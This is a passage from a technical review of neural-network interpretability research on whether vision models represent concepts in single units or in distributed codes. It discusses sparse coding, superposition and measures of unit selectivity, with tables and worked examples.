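Each cluster can serve as a detector, because the closer a new list is to the cluster's centre, the more likely the part is present. The researchers tested the clusters on new pictures in which people had marked points such as headlights, bicycle seats and wing tips. For every part, they compared the best cluster with the best single unit and with a linear classifier trained on marked examples. The table gives the average precision over the parts of each object.

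| Object | Best single unit | Best cluster | Classifier trained on marked parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Bicycle | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Motorbike | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Bus | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Train | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Aeroplane | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Some parts had good single units. The best one for car wheels scored 0.86, against 0.94 for the best cluster. The gap was wider for rear lights, at 0.19 against 0.36. There were as many clusters as units, so the clusters' higher scores did not come from having more candidates. But the clusters did have an advantage, because the researchers made a separate set for each kind of object, while the network uses the same units for all of ImageNet.

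Without the rescaling, the clusters' score for cars fell to 0.35, below that of the single units. Wang and colleagues suggest that the relative pattern across units carries the visual information and its overall strength does not, which is hard to reconcile with interpreting units one at a time. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) builds on the same idea, using patterns of which units are on or off. Its method selects a small group of units and collects the pictures that put them in similar states. These pictures tend to share a concept, and the method can find subclasses that have no label.

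Fong and Vedaldi made a much broader comparison, using 1,189 of Broden's concepts and an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Their first task was to outline a concept in a picture. Like Network Dissection, they kept only the positions where a unit's response was in its top 0.5%. Then they learned a weight for each unit, added up the weighted masks and marked the pixels where the total was high enough. Their second task was to decide whether a picture contained the concept, using a weighted sum of each unit's average response across the picture.

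A single unit is a combination in which all the other weights are zero, so the best combination can never do worse than the best unit on the pictures used to fit the weights. The comparison is informative only on new pictures. There, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 76% to 92% of concepts in the outlining task, depending on the layer, and for 85% to 90% in the other task. One might expect a single unit to be enough for a colour such as green, but combinations also did better for colours, in some cases by a factor of four.

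The lowest figure, 76%, comes from outlining concepts with the last filter layer, where Network Dissection finds the most object detectors. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures mainly to concepts with few examples and to objects too small for the layer's coarse maps. In the second task, 103 of the 133 failures in that layer involved concepts with at most 20 training pictures. These failures are therefore weak evidence for dedicated units.

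The combinations needed were often small. In the last filter layer, outlining worked best with about eight of the 256 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For materials and parts, adding more units made the results worse, probably because the extra weights were hard to learn. Deciding whether a concept was present took about 15 units for scenes and up to 50 for most other types.

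Combinations helped most with ordinary examples. In many pictures of dogs, the best dog unit never crossed its threshold, so it outlined nothing. Even when the learned combination did poorly, it still gave recognisable outlines for most pictures. The case for concept units relies heavily on each unit's strongest responses, and these results address that weakness.

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often one unit was the best for several concepts. About 15% of the units in the first layer were the best for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task, while many units in the later layers were never the best for any. A shared unit does not always mix unrelated things. Unit 66 in the last filter layer responded to sheep, horses and cows, but mainly to their torsos. It can be described as a shared unit for three animals or as a unit for farm animal torsos, a concept that Broden does not list. The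 second claim of the distributed view is harder to establish than the first because whether a unit counts as shared depends on the list of concepts.

For 82% of the concepts in the last filter layer, units that outlined the concept better on their own also tended to get larger learned weights in the combination. This connects the two views, since single units that match a concept well are often the main contributors to a code that also depends on weaker units. Similar things also had similar combinations, the kind of overlap that helps a code generalise. The combination closest to that for "dog" was the one for "cat", with a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical proportions.

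### One layer with several codes

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a network that recognises faces. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a 101-layer convolutional network trained on 5.7 million images to identify which of 58,020 people each image showed. After training, its engineers removed the output layer, leaving a top layer of 512 units. To recognise a person, the network compares the activations of these units for two photographs.

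The test set contained about 22,000 images of 3,531 people. To measure identification, the researchers formed two random groups of 5,562 images each and compared every image in one group with every image in the other, for nearly 31 million pairs. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random pair of images of the same person gets a higher similarity score than a random pair of images of different people. This measure ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. They then deleted units at random, drawing 50 samples for each number of remaining units.

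| Units kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 512 | about 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 |

Accuracy hardly fell until only 16 units, 3% of the layer, remained, and it did not depend on which units were left. Parde and colleagues correlated the responses of every pair of units and ruled out the explanation that the layer contains many copies of the same few cues. The correlations centred on zero, and 95% were between −0.17 and 0.17.

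The figures also agree with what one would expect if each unit added independent evidence. If the similarities follow bell curves, the area of 0.72 for two units corresponds to a separation of 0.82 standard deviations. Going from two units to four should multiply this separation by √2, and going from two to 16 should multiply it by √8. The predicted areas are 0.80 and 0.95, which match the values the researchers measured. The match is only suggestive, because it depends on the assumption about bell curves.

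Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variation in a unit's response on average, and for at least 66% in every unit. Grouping the images at random would account for about 16%, because there were so many people and so few images of each. All 512 units therefore help to tell people apart, but none is dedicated to a particular person.

Parde and colleagues then tried to read gender and viewpoint (the angle of the head) from the same units, with very different results. A linear classifier using all 512 units labelled gender correctly for 91.1% of images, and its accuracy declined steadily as they removed units. A linear model estimated viewpoint to within 7.35 degrees on average, but it needed nearly half of the units to be accurate and did no better than chance with 32. Gender accounted for only 0.45% of the variation in an average unit, and viewpoint for 0.2%.

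For this reason, the researchers argue that "sparse" and "distributed" should describe how a layer codes a particular attribute. In the network's top layer, a handful of units are enough to read identity fairly well, while viewpoint takes hundreds, so calling the whole layer sparse or distributed would be wrong for at least one of the two. By "sparse" they mean here that a few highly informative units are enough, which can be true of a layer without population sparseness. They also describe the identity code as essentially distributed, since the information is spread over every unit.

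Their results suggest how recordings from single units can mislead. An experimenter recording from this layer would find units that respond strongly to some people and weakly to others, and might describe each unit as tuned to the people it responds to most, even though its weak responses are just as useful for telling people apart. The experimenter would also find no units for gender or viewpoint and might wrongly conclude that the layer had discarded both.

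Identity, gender and viewpoint are easier to find in directions that combine many units. Parde and colleagues used principal component analysis to replace the 512 units with 512 new directions, ordered by how much the responses vary along each. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 directions, gender in those from 150 to 200, and viewpoint in the rest. Every unit mixed directions from all three groups. The researchers also argue that nothing in training would align units with meaningful directions. This argument is harder to apply to object classifiers, because random mixtures of AlexNet's units matched far fewer concepts than the units themselves did.

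Even face networks may differ from one another in how they represent identity. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found a subset of identity-selective units in another pre-trained network. These units could also tell new faces apart, and manipulating the network showed that they were important for recognition. This finding is compatible with a distributed code, but not with one in which any random handful of units would recognize faces equally well.

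### One unit against eight in a vision transformer

A more recent comparison uses a vision transformer, an image classifier that cuts the picture into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them instead of sliding filters over the picture. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, studied one called DeiT-III, mainly to learn whether pruning (setting many of a network's weights to zero) makes the network easier to understand. One worry was that pruning might spread each class over more units.

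Zhang used 100 ImageNet classes with 50 pictures each. For every class and every block of layers, Zhang used half of the pictures to rank the units by how well each one separated the class from the other 99. Zhang then trained a probe (a small classifier that computes a weighted sum) to recognise the class from the top few units, and tested it on the other half. The table gives the area under the curve for the early blocks (1 to 6).

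| Weights removed | Best single unit | Eight units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.782 | 0.884 |
| 70% | 0.766 | 0.880 |
| 90% | 0.702 | 0.857 |

All three models had two rounds of extra training. The best unit alone predicts the class fairly well, but eight units together predict it clearly better. They are still much less informative than eight independent units as good as the best one, which would have given an area of about 0.99 without pruning. The added units must therefore be weaker, correlated, or both. Pruning also reduced the best unit's performance more than the group's, as one would expect if other units could make up for part of the loss.

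Classes were much easier to read from the late blocks (7 to 11), where the probes scored 0.963 without pruning and 0.948 with 90% of the weights removed. As in AlexNet, class information becomes easier to read from selected units closer to the output.

### Information that is available and information that is used

Most of these experiments are limited because they rely on a newly trained readout, which shows what information a layer contains but not necessarily what the network uses. For example, Fong and Vedaldi's method learned the weights that outline "green" in AlexNet, and the network itself may never compute that weighted sum.

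A probe can also need fewer units than the network uses. If a layer has two identical units, for example, a probe needs only one of them, while the network may rely on both. The number of units a probe needs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number the network uses.

Viewpoint in the face network illustrates the problem. The network was trained to recognise a person from any angle, so the viewpoint information in its units need not help with the task and may simply be left over from the image. The evidence for identity is stronger because Parde and colleagues trained no readout for it. They compared the units' responses directly, as the network does when it identifies a face, so deleting units changed the procedure the network itself uses.

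As with concept units, finding out what a network uses requires interfering with it. Zhang did this in the transformer by searching for the components behind each class decision. For each of the 100 classes, a program learned which of 74,160 components to keep and fixed the rest at their average activity. The aim was to keep as few components as possible while preserving the model's own decisions about whether a picture showed the class.

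In the unpruned model, the resulting group, or circuit, contained an average of 15.0% of the components, about 11,000. The average component therefore belonged to the circuits of 15 of the 100 classes, but 2.7% of the components belonged to at least 90% of the circuits, compared with 0.2% when Zhang chose the same number of components at random. These results, obtained without a new readout, support both claims of the distributed view, at least for this transformer.

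In a second test, Zhang checked whether the circuits mattered to their own classes by removing 70% of the model's weights in one step, without extra training, and then restoring only the weights inside one class's circuit. Accuracy on American alligators fell from 92% to 48% after the removal and returned to 92% after the restoration. Across all 100 classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage, measured by the log probability the model assigned to the correct class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random components, undid at most 42%.

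The size of a circuit is less certain than its importance. The circuits reproduced the model's decisions only partly, with an average agreement of 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their size also depended on how strongly the program penalised each extra component. On a subset of 20 classes, a fourfold increase in the penalty reduced the average circuit from 20.6% of the components to 7.5%, which is still more than 5,000 components.

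## The sparse-coding argument for concept-like units

Training on labels alone does not favor concept units, because a classifier's final weighted sum can identify a class from a mixture of units as well as from a single unit. The sparse-coding argument is that networks would develop concept units because, under four conditions, they are the most efficient way to represent a picture.

1. The causes of images are sparse. A cause is anything that helps determine what a picture looks like, such as a lamp, a wheel or a patch of fur, and each cause is absent from most pictures.
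2. A unit's activity is never negative.
3. Activity is costly, so among codes that carry the same information, training ends with one that has little activity.
4. The layer has enough units for all the causes.

If all four premises hold, the sparsest code that keeps the information has a separate unit for each cause. Such a unit is a concept unit only if a person could also name the cause, and none of the premises guarantees that.

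### What it costs to mix two causes

Suppose a layer has two units, and pictures have two possible causes, a lamp and a dog. Neither appears in 80% of pictures, only a lamp appears in 10%, and only a dog appears in 10%. A dedicated code assigns one unit to each cause, and that unit's response is 1 when its cause is present and 0 otherwise.

Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives a mixed code. Its first unit responds with (lamp − dog)/√2 and its second with (lamp + dog)/√2. The first unit's response to a dog alone would be −0.71, so the mixed code adds 0.71 to that unit's response for every picture to keep it from going negative.

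| Picture shows | Share of pictures | Dedicated units | Squared activity | Mixed units | Squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.71 and 0 | 0.5 |
| Lamp | 10% | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1.41 and 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Dog | 10% | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 and 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.2 | | 0.7 |

The sparse-coding penalty is 3.5 times as large for the mixed code, but a linear readout works equally well with either code. For example, 0.71 times the sum of the two mixed units, minus 0.5, is 1 when the picture shows a lamp and 0 when it does not.

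The mixed code has a larger average sum of squares only because its activities must be non-negative. A rotation does not change the sum of squares, so without the added 0.71 the mixed code would also average 0.2. How much the difference matters depends on sparseness. If the lamp and the dog each appeared independently in half of all pictures, the dedicated code would average 1.0 and the mixed code 1.5. The difference would still be 0.5, but that is only half of the dedicated code's average.

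A fair comparison also requires a fixed scale, because any network can halve all its responses and double its readout weights. This cuts squared activity to a quarter without changing any score. The two codes in the table have the same total variance, so neither gains this advantage.

### A sparse code for natural images

In the example, someone has already listed the causes. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a program can find sparse components in photographs without any labels. Their program rebuilds a small patch of a photograph as a sum of templates, each multiplied by a coefficient. It looks for templates φ and coefficients a that minimise

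cost = Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, where σ sets their scale and λ sets how much sparseness counts relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried several functions for S, including the absolute value, with similar results. With the absolute value, coefficients of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while two coefficients of about 0.71 give a penalty of about 1.41, although the squares add up to 1 in both cases. Spreading activity therefore increases this penalty even when coefficients can be negative, so it does not need the second premise, whereas a penalty on squared activity does.

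For each patch, the program first found the coefficients that gave the lowest total of reconstruction error and sparseness penalty with the current templates. Then it adjusted the templates slightly to reduce the remaining error. Olshausen and Field used 192 templates and patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten nature photographs. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the templates showed a short edge or bar with a particular position, orientation and width. These templates closely resembled the patterns that drive simple cells, which are neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex. Principal component analysis, which has no sparseness penalty, gave patterns that stretched across the whole patch.

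Training made the code sparser. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, rose from 7 to 20 at the same reconstruction error. When the researchers tested the program on artificial images they had built from known sparse components, it recovered those components.

This is good evidence for the first premise at the scale of edges, but no evidence that a dog's head is a sparse component in the same sense. Olshausen and Field left the neurons at later stages of vision as an open problem. Their program also had a sparseness penalty, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

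### When labels are enough to recover the causes

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) worked out what a classifier should learn if its labels depend on hidden causes. In their model, an unknown but reversible process turns the causes into a picture, and the network turns the picture into the responses of a hidden layer. A readout then computes a weighted sum of these responses for each class and applies a softmax. The true label probabilities come from the causes in the same way.

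The number of units the layer needs depends on how many independent weighted sums of the causes affect the labels. Zhou and Klindt call this number the effective dimension. For example, if stripes and hooves affected the class scores only through their sum, together they would contribute one dimension.

Their first theorem covers layers with at least as many units as effective dimensions. At the lowest possible training loss, everything the readout uses from such a layer is a linear mixture of the causes. The proof compares pairs of classes, such as "zebra" and "horse". The logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities equals the difference between their scores. At the lowest loss, the network's probabilities match the true ones, so computing this difference from the units or from the causes must give the same result. Both calculations are weighted sums, so with enough pairs of classes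 the responses must be weighted sums of the causes.

This is a strong result, because the network could have combined the causes in far more complicated ways. But it allows any mixture of the causes, including the mixed code for lamps and dogs, and it doesn't constrain activity that the readout ignores.

The second theorem shows that when there are fewer units than effective dimensions, the best code is generally not linear in the causes. A linear code with too few units discards at least one direction among the causes, so pictures that differ only in that direction get the same label probabilities. The proof shows that a small nonlinear adjustment can always improve such a code unless the readout treats all classes alike, in which case the network does no better than guessing.

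The third theorem is an exact version of the sparse-coding argument. It shows that each unit responds to exactly one cause if several conditions hold. The numbers of units, causes and effective dimensions must be equal. Causes and units must be non-negative, and within each class the causes must vary independently and follow an exponential distribution, so that weak values are common and strong ones rare. The layer's total variance within classes must be fixed, and training must end with the code that has the least squared activity among those with the lowest loss.

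Mixing raises a unit's average response when weights can't be negative. This increases its mean squared activity, which equals its variance plus its squared mean. Take two independent causes, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. Two dedicated units each have a mean squared activity of 2, for a total of 4. Now suppose one unit responds with 0.8 times the first cause plus 0.6 times the second, and the other does the reverse. Each unit still has a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, but its mean is 1.4, so its mean squared activity is 1 + 1.96 = 2.96 and the total is 5.92. If negative weights were possible, the second unit could respond with 0.8 times the second cause minus 0.6 times the first. Its mean would be 0.2, and the total would be 4 again.

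The last theorem concerns layers with fewer units than causes. Suppose two units respond to three causes. The first cause produces the responses 1 and 0, the second 0 and 1, and the third 1 and 1. Responses of 2 and 2 must come from the third cause at strength 2 if only one cause can be present at a time, but they could also come from the first two, each at strength 2, if two causes can be present together. One can recover the causes from mixed units if no two sparse combinations of causes produce the same responses. Zhou and Klindt prove that a trained network preserves this property if the labels depend on the causes through measurements that have it and the network has at least as many units as effective dimensions. This theorem suggests why a sparse autoencoder might find causes that single units do not show.

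The third and fourth theorems assume different kinds of data. The theorem about dedicated units assumes that the label comes first and produces the causes, as when a person decides to write a 7 and then draws one. The theorem about recovery from mixed units assumes that the causes come first and the label depends on them, as when someone labels an existing photograph. By Zhou and Klindt's own description, labelled photographs therefore fall under the theorem about mixed units, not the one about dedicated units.

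### Tests with known causes

To test the theorem about dedicated units, Zhou and Klindt created data with five causes and 100 classes. A fixed network scrambled the causes into inputs, and a second network with five output units learned to classify those inputs. The researchers matched each unit with a different cause and averaged the correlations between the pairs, so a score of 1 means every unit follows a single cause.

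All versions recovered the causes almost perfectly up to a linear mixture. The main comparison did not use weight decay, a common training method that steadily shrinks a network's weights. Dedicated units appeared there only when the causes were sparse and non-negative and a rectifier kept the units from going negative, and even then they formed slowly. Adding weight decay helped a great deal. The table covers ten runs at each setting, with up to a million updates per run.

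| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column includes only successful runs. If a network with five units often fails to separate five causes in a million updates, the theorem may have little bearing on a large classifier whose training stops long before it reaches the optimal code.

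Zhou and Klindt then broke the assumptions one at a time, using the strongest weight decay.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Units can go negative | 0.968 |
| Causes correlate at 0.5 within a class | 0.968 |
| Causes follow a log-normal distribution | 0.668 |
| Causes have a random 10% of their signs flipped | 0.770 |
| Causes have a random 50% of their signs flipped | 0.049 |

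The second row is surprising because the proof requires non-negative units, yet with weight decay, the units separated the causes almost as well without a rectifier to keep them non-negative. Whether the causes themselves were non-negative mattered far more. Zhou and Klindt point out that their assumptions together are sufficient for dedicated units, but that the experiments do not show each is necessary.

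Another assumption is that the causes are equally unpredictable in every class, as measured by entropy. A large violation lowered the score to 0.662, but adding a constant for each class to the readout restored it to 0.962. Zhou and Klindt also assume that all classes are equally common, which they consider easy to relax. Their most basic doubt is whether real images have a true set of sparse causes, and they suspect no data could settle this question.

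They tested the second theorem with eight effective dimensions and between two and ten units. With fewer than eight units, a nonlinear network always matched the true probabilities better than a linear one. With eight or more, both networks matched the probabilities almost exactly.

To test recovery from mixed units, they used 16 causes and eight units, with one to three causes present at a time. This test skipped the scrambling and fed the causes directly into a linear code. Given the way the units mixed the causes, a method that searched for sparse solutions recovered all 16 almost perfectly. An ordinary linear readout recovered about half of the variation, as expected with half as many units as causes. Without information about the mixture, a dictionary-learning method scored about 0.86 when only one cause was present at a time, and clearly less with two or three. Researchers who study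 real networks also lack this information, so recovery is harder in practice than the theorem alone might suggest.

### Rare features can share units

Sparseness can also lead to units that each respond to several features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features and then reconstruct the list. Each feature was zero most of the time, and a rectifier at the output set negative values to zero.

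In one experiment, networks had five dimensions in which to store 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was always present, the networks stored the five most important ones at right angles to one another and ignored the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to overlap first, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

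The simplest case has one dimension for two equally important features. The dimension could represent only the first feature, in which case the best guess for the second is its average. It could also hold the first feature minus the second, so that positive values represent the first and negative values the second. Sharing the dimension this way works perfectly unless both features are present, when they partly cancel out. The table gives the expected squared error if the features occur independently and each has a random strength between 0 and 1 when present.

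| Chance that each feature is present | Error with one feature ignored | Error with both sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Sharing is better until each feature is present about 57% of the time. At 10%, it cuts the error by about nine tenths.

These results do not carry over directly to a classifier's units. The shared dimension in this example takes negative values, which a rectified unit cannot. In the basic toy model, one could rotate the whole middle layer without changing the output, so the model shows when features share directions but not when they share units. Its networks also had unlimited training data. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this restriction and studies networks that overfit a limited number of examples.

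Whether sparse causes get dedicated or shared units depends mostly on the number of useful causes per unit. With enough units, sharing adds interference and activity without any benefit. If there are too few, the network has to drop some causes or let some share units. Sharing is then worthwhile if the causes are similar in importance and rarely occur together. For example, a lamp and a whale would interfere less often than a lamp and a bed, because they appear together less often.

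The effect of interference also depends on what follows the layer. In the toy model, the output rectifier can remove small amounts of interference. A classifier's middle layers are also followed by a rectifier, but its last hidden layer feeds straight into the class scores, so interference there affects the scores directly. One would therefore expect less sharing near the output. This fits Agrawal, Girshick and Malik's finding that AlexNet's code became much more local in its last hidden layer, although that layer's closer position to the labels could explain the change by itself.

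A unit that responds to several things does not prove that its layer has too few units. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a layer can represent every feature at right angles to the others and still have mixed units, because the features' directions need not line up with the units. The mixed code for lamps and dogs is an example.

### Several items at once

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Bristol, argue in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014) that networks need selective units when they must keep several items active at once, because distributed patterns can become ambiguous when overlaid. This reason for dedicated units does not depend on any need to limit activity.

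Martin's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, illustrates the problem with an example from 1961. Four units stand for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom". They can represent one shape and its position, but when a triangle and a square are on the screen, one above the other, all four units are on and you can't tell from them which shape is at the top. Psychologists call this the superposition catastrophe.

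In the term "superposition catastrophe", "superposition" has an older meaning than in the work of Elhage and colleagues. It means that the patterns for several items are active at the same time. In the newer sense, features can share units even if no two of them are ever active together.

In the 1961 example, every unit already represents something we can name. Resolving the ambiguity would require units for combinations, such as "triangle at the top". The argument therefore supports dedicated units for whatever items a network must distinguish, which need not be the simplest concepts.

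Bowers and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry activity over from one step to the next, to read a list of three-letter words and then report them all together. The networks had 200 hidden units. With a vocabulary of 30 words, more units became selective for single words as the lists grew longer. In the hardest condition, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a selective unit. With 300 words, there weren't enough units to have one per word, and the networks developed units for letters instead. The networks had no letter units after training on single words, six on average with lists of three, and 28 with lists of five or seven.

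Martin sets out several weaknesses in the evidence. The researchers measured selectivity with only one word at a time, so a unit for the letter "n" might respond to something else later in a list. With 300 words and lists of seven, the networks got only about 20% of lists right. A selective unit could also be part of a distributed code. In similar experiments, Martin did not find that a greater risk of ambiguity led to more highly selective units.

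In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) trained similar networks to recall words in order. A network that had learned 30 words failed almost completely on new ones. One that had learned 300 recalled new words very well and had developed units for letters, which complicates the usual view that local codes generalise poorly. This code is local only for letters, however, so words that share letters have overlapping codes, and that overlap could explain the network's success on new words.

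An image classifier has less need to keep items apart. A lamp on the left and a dog on the right activate units at different positions, so their activations do not blend until the network combines those positions. ResNet-50 combines them only at the end, when it averages each feature map. It is also usually trained to give one label per picture rather than list everything in view.

### The premises in a real classifier

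Many objects are plausibly sparse causes, since most photographs contain no lamp and no whale. Other causes, such as scene brightness or camera angle, are present in every photograph and can vary in either direction from an average. The tests with flipped signs suggest that such causes are unlikely to get their own units. In the face network that Parde and colleagues studied, viewpoint was indeed spread over hundreds of units. But identity was also spread over all the units, even though a person is either in a photograph or not. This may be because the layer had only 512 units for 58,020 people.

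Non-negative activity is the easiest premise to check. It holds in any layer with a rectifier, including the averaged maps at the end of ResNet-50. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) explain how a rectifier might favour single units. If only one of a layer's units has a positive total input for a picture, the rectifier sets all the others to zero, and that unit alone has to represent the picture. Units that are often active alone should then be easier to interpret.

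They tested this on an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. A unit counted as easy to interpret if the five pictures that activated it most were similar by another network's measure. Units that tended to be active together with the rest of the layer scored lower, as predicted. This supports a link between sparse activity and interpretable units, but only for the strongest responses. Clusters of activity across many units still scored higher than single units.

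The argument's weakest premise is that activity is penalised. A classifier's usual training loss depends only on its output scores, so it does not penalise activity. Weight decay is at best an indirect substitute, because it shrinks weights rather than responses. It can even favour stronger responses, since these let the readout use smaller weights.

Measured activity does not look like the sparsest possible code either. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 28% of responses are above zero, far more than one would expect if each unit responded only to one kind of object. Many of these responses may be weak and add little to the sparsity penalty, but the next layer still receives them.

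With 1,000 classes, the effective dimension is at most 999, because only differences between class scores affect the probabilities. ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, which is enough to recover the causes up to a linear mixture if the rest of Zhou and Klindt's model holds. But that is too many to meet the conditions for dedicated units, which require the number of units to equal the effective dimension.

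Surplus units need not mix concepts. Replacing one unit with two copies, each with 0.71 times its response, leaves both the total variance and the squared activity unchanged. Such copies would be consistent with the roughly ten detectors per object that Network Dissection found in ResNet-152. However, Zhou and Klindt's theorems apply only to a layer that feeds directly into the class scores, not to earlier layers, where the number of useful edges, textures and parts has no such limit.

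One of Martin's experiments comes close to testing the whole argument, though in fully connected rather than convolutional networks. The networks classified handwritten digits, and Martin added a mark of four bright pixels to every picture, in a different place for each of the ten digits. Each mark was a cause that was either present or absent, appeared in about a tenth of the pictures, and identified the digit. The units had rectifiers, and even the smallest networks had several times as many units as marks.

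If each mark had its own dedicated units, a typical unit would have been active for about 10% of the pictures. Instead, the average unit was active for 74%, compared with 70% without the marks. Average selectivity rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, where 1 means that a threshold on the unit's activity perfectly separates one digit from the rest. The networks clearly used the marks, since they learned the task in less than half the time. But their training stopped after about 88,000 updates on average, fewer than Zhou and Klindt's much smaller networks typically needed even with the strongest weight decay. Longer training with a real penalty on activity might have produced more dedicated units.

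## How selective single units are, and why the measures disagree

Part of the dispute over concept units is about measurement. Researchers can call the same unit almost perfectly selective for a class or a poor detector of it, depending on which measure they use.

### Five measures and one unit

The class selectivity index compares two averages:

selectivity index = (m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

Here m1 is the unit's mean response to its preferred class, the one with the highest mean, and m2 is its mean response to all other images. After a rectifier, the index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted the index from neuroscience in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They averaged each unit's map before comparing classes, and they warned that a unit with a little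 information about every class would score low.

Precision among the top images is the share of a unit's most strongly activating images, often the top 60 or 100, that belong to one class.

Hit rate and false-alarm rate require a threshold on the unit's response:

hit rate = class images above the threshold / all class images

false-alarm rate = other images above the threshold / all other images

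Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. It is 0 for a unit that carries no information about the class and 1 for a perfect detector. Researchers usually report its highest value over all thresholds and classes.

Strict local selectivity is the most demanding measure. A unit has it for a class only if every image in the class activates the unit more than any image outside the class does.

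Suppose a collection has 50,000 images, with 50 in each of 1,000 classes. A unit is fully on for 40 of the 50 images in its class and for 1% of the images in other classes (about 500), and off for the rest.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index | (0.8 − 0.01) / (0.8 + 0.01) | 0.98 |
| Hit rate | 40 / 50 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate | 500 / 49,950 | 0.01 |
| Informedness | 0.80 − 0.01 | 0.79 |
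| Share of active images that belong to the class | 40 / 540 | 0.07 |
| Strict local selectivity | 10 class images silent, 500 others active | No |

Precision among the top 60 images depends on how ties are broken, because all 540 active images activate this unit equally. A random 60 of them would include about four from the class, for a precision of 0.07. If the 40 class images activated the unit very slightly more than the rest, precision would rise to 0.67, while the selectivity index would hardly change.

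The results differ so much because the class is rare. Other images outnumber it by 999 to 1, so 1% of them is over 12 times as many as 80% of the class. If the class made up half of the collection, it would also make up 99% of the images that activate the unit. For an on-off unit, the selectivity index is this hypothetical share rescaled to run from 0 to 1 (twice the share, minus 1), so it doesn't depend on how rare the class actually is.

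### Gale and colleagues' search for object detectors

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied all of these measures to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through an AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the last filter layer and 4,977 in the two hidden layers after it, where each unit gives a single response instead of a map.

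None of the units had strict local selectivity. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 among their top 60 images. The researchers also measured a graded version of strict local selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class does. The highest share was 8%, for a unit that responded to monarch butterflies.

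The table shows four units that each ranked first in their layer on either the selectivity index or precision, which is calculated here over the top 100 images. The third is the monarch unit with the 8% figure.

| Layer | Selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| First layer after the filters | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Last filter layer | 0.55 | 0.77 |

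Across all units, the index correlated at only 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with informedness. It often failed to single out one class. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

Gale and colleagues point out that many images do not activate a unit at all, which can raise the index. Choosing the preferred class after seeing the responses raises it further. If a unit responded to a random 1% of the 50,000 images in the example above, the average class would have 0.5 active images, but the class with the most would usually have four. Its mean response would be 0.08, against 0.01 for the rest, so the unit would have a selectivity index of 0.78 even though its responses are unrelated to class. Its informedness would be only 0.07. With about 720 images per class, as in the AlexNet test, such a unit would still have an index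 of about 0.4.

Another monarch unit, in the first layer after the filters, shows how much measured selectivity depends on the threshold. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, well above the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required of an object detector. But the collection had 1,241 monarch images, so the hit rate at that threshold was only 5%, and 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold to maximise informedness gave a respectable score of 0.82, but nearly all the images above the new threshold showed something other than monarchs.

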